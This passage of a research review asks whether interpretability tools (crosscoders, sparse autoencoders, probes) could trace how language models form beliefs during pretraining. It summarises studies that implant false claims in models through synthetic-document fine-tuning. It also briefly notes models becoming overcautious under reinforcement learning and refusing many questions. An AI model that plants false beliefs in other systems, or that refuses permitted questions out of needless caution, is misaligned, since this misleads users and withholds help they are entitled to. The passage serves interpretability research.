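Neither experiment identifies what represents an individual fact inside the model. Some researchers look for such representations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. But the features in separately trained dictionaries don't match one to one, so it is hard to tell which feature at one checkpoint corresponds to which at another.

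Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for many checkpoints at once. They applied it to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B:

vector at checkpoint t ≈ constant for t + sum over features of (activity of the feature × its direction at t)

A feature's activity on a given token is the same at every checkpoint, but its direction vector can differ between checkpoints. The vector's length at a checkpoint indicates how strong the feature is there.

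Most features that emerged during training began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their directions before and after that point were nearly perpendicular. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a related problem in the output weights of Pythia-160M, where a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones. A direction that represents "paracetamol is safe" in a finished model may therefore not have had the same meaning earlier in training.

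Crosscoders get around this by computing each feature's activity from all the checkpoints together, including the last. A long direction at an early checkpoint therefore shows that the vectors there varied with the feature, but the model at that checkpoint may not have used it. Ge and colleagues tested use separately by removing features at checkpoints throughout training. Removing a few dozen disrupted simple skills such as making a verb agree with its subject. This test shows whether the model uses the features at each checkpoint, but not whether their formation produced the skill.

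A feature can also appear at a different point in training from the mechanism with the same name. In Pythia-6.9B, features for induction emerged mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, although Yin and Steinhardt had found induction heads in Pythia models at around step 1,000. The later features may be specific to certain kinds of text, or the gap may arise because Ge and colleagues examined only one layer.

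*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) gives the clearest example of a model changing internally while its behaviour stays almost the same. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. It then hardly changed up to 286 billion tokens, while the features that contributed most to the answers kept changing. Detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" gave way to detectors for whole grammatical classes. Bayazit et al. mostly estimated each feature's contribution from gradients, which they acknowledge does not guarantee a causal effect.

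Many of the features in such a dictionary may matter little for what the model predicts. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* that, across seven models, preserving a model's predictions required substantially less than rebuilding its internal activity.

Only one of these studies makes a claim about prediction. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) identified about 50 long-lived features in each of two Pythia models. When their method compared one of these with another feature from step 1,000, using only the tokens on which each was active at that step, it ranked the long-lived one higher about 80% of the time. But the method predicts which features will last, not when the model's behaviour will change, and the researchers trained and tested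 it on features from the same run. Removing the long-lived features together from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for a similar group of less stable features, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Much of the effect came from features that mark byte boundaries, which have little to do with beliefs.

A feature also usually represents a concept, while a belief is a claim about a concept. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports clear thresholds in training time and model size at which features for semantic categories emerge. A feature for medicines could emerge while the model still had no settled belief about whether paracetamol is safe.

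### Beliefs that researchers implant

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) come closest to measuring belief itself. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In their most successful method, synthetic document fine-tuning, they generated 40,000 documents written as if the claim were true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained the model on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

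They then tested how deep the belief went in three ways:

- **Generality.** The model had to write software for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without being asked about the claim.
- **Robustness.** A second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.
- **Internal representation.** A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, had to sort statements into true and false.

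Another model judged the answers, and the researchers left out ambiguous ones. Most of the plausible claims did well on the first two tests. Claims that contradicted basic science were much more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but picked it out as false when asked to criticise a text. The shape of a single curve for this belief would depend on which question the researchers plotted.

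The probe results are a reason for caution about plotting an internal measure of belief. A standard probe classed most of the implanted claims as true, but it did the same when the researchers had only asserted the claims in a persuasive prompt. Models often abandoned these prompted claims when challenged, so the probe can't distinguish a firm belief from a temporary assumption. A stricter probe, tested on Llama 3.1 8B, separated most implanted falsehoods from true statements but missed the most plausible ones. The difference it detected may also come from the style of the synthetic documents, which use more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

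In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to accept whatever facts appeared in a special part of the prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but under repeated objections the models abandoned the resulting beliefs more readily than beliefs implanted with documents. Such a belief depends on the prompt as well as the weights, so a series of checkpoints alone could not trace it.

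Slocum and colleagues show that models can represent an implanted claim much as they represent true ones, and that training on the documents produced the new behaviour. They did not alter the representation to test whether the answers depended on it. They also compared models only before and after fine-tuning, so they have no training curve that could have predicted the change. Saving checkpoints while implanting a claim could provide one, since they know when the training starts and which documents are responsible.

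Such a curve would need controls, because a probe's output can change for reasons unrelated to the claim being probed. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studied a small transformer in which a linear distinction between true and false appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, long after the model had memorised its facts perfectly. If this happened in pretraining, a probe's output for "paracetamol is safe" could jump even though the model's stored information about the drug had not changed. Plotting the probe's output for unrelated facts on the same graph would reveal this, because all the curves would jump together.

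### Which checkpoints researchers can get

Most of these studies depend on a few families of open models. The table gives the sizes and checkpoints that the researchers used.

| Family | Parameters | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million to 6.9 billion | 154 available, from step 0 to step 143,000 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens (1B model) |
| OLMo 2 | 1 and 7 billion | 21 billion to 4 trillion tokens |
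| BLOOM | 1 billion | 550 million to 341 billion tokens |

Besides checkpoints, experiments such as those of Chang and colleagues need the optimiser state and the training data in its original order. OLMo's developers publish both.

Researchers currently have to choose between models with early checkpoints and more capable models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested how models match items to labels in a prompt. OLMo 2 could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint examined, so the researchers could not observe when this ability began. Xu had the same problem with the formation of induction heads in OLMoE. The researchers could date a later ability, withholding a label when none of the examples fits, to between 315 and 839 billion tokens in the 1-billion-parameter model. Pythia has much earlier checkpoints, but Pythia-1.4B performed at chance on the task throughout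 training.

Following a belief through a larger model would also take a lot of computation. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to compare three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model at a single layer, and they expect difficulties above 7 billion parameters. The memory and computation that Ge and colleagues needed grew in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

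Developers of frontier models generally keep their pretraining checkpoints private, so only their own staff could make such plots. Researchers at these companies have published related work on other models. Zucchet did his research at Google DeepMind, using a model with 44 million parameters. Slocum's study, two of whose co-authors work at Anthropic, used open models and did not track the internal measure during training.

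A plot that ended with pretraining would also miss changes made by later fine-tuning. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge about the original ones within a few hundred steps. Its attention patterns changed very little, so a plot of the recall circuit would have looked almost flat while the facts disappeared. A simpler experiment pointed to changes in the MLPs as the cause of the loss.

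Reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a high score, can also change a model's answers without changing its beliefs. If it rewards caution about medicines, a model may start telling everyone to consult a doctor, and a measure of its belief about paracetamol based on its answers would then fall. Refusals already complicate simpler tests. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the model's training data ended, the unaltered model declined to answer about half the time.

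### Whether a measure needs a solved algorithm

Internal measures have repeatedly changed while behaviour stayed the same, which is a reason for optimism. Excluded loss rose before grokking, attention patterns improved during the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues studied, and grammatical features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. A similar measure might show a model moving towards a belief before its answers changed.

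The argument against using such plots to trace a belief is that researchers derived the best-tested measures from algorithms they had already reverse-engineered, and doing that for modular addition took a lot of manual work. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model comes to treat a claim as true.

Crosscoders and probes weaken this objection, because researchers can train them without knowing the algorithm. But their results are hard to interpret. A crosscoder produces thousands of features that someone has to label and test, and a probe can give the same result for a firm belief and for a claim the model has just read in its prompt.

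Researchers can best test such measures on implanted beliefs. They could use some claims to choose a measure, then apply it unchanged to new claims as the model learns them, with true claims and unrelated facts as controls. They could also disturb the internal representation partway through training and check whether the belief still formed. Until a measure has passed these tests, a rising curve labelled "believes that paracetamol is safe" would be weak evidence that a frontier model was forming that belief. Even then, researchers would need to check the measure on facts learned from ordinary text, because 40,000 documents written to support one claim are very different from the scattered and conflicting texts from which a model normally learns about a drug.
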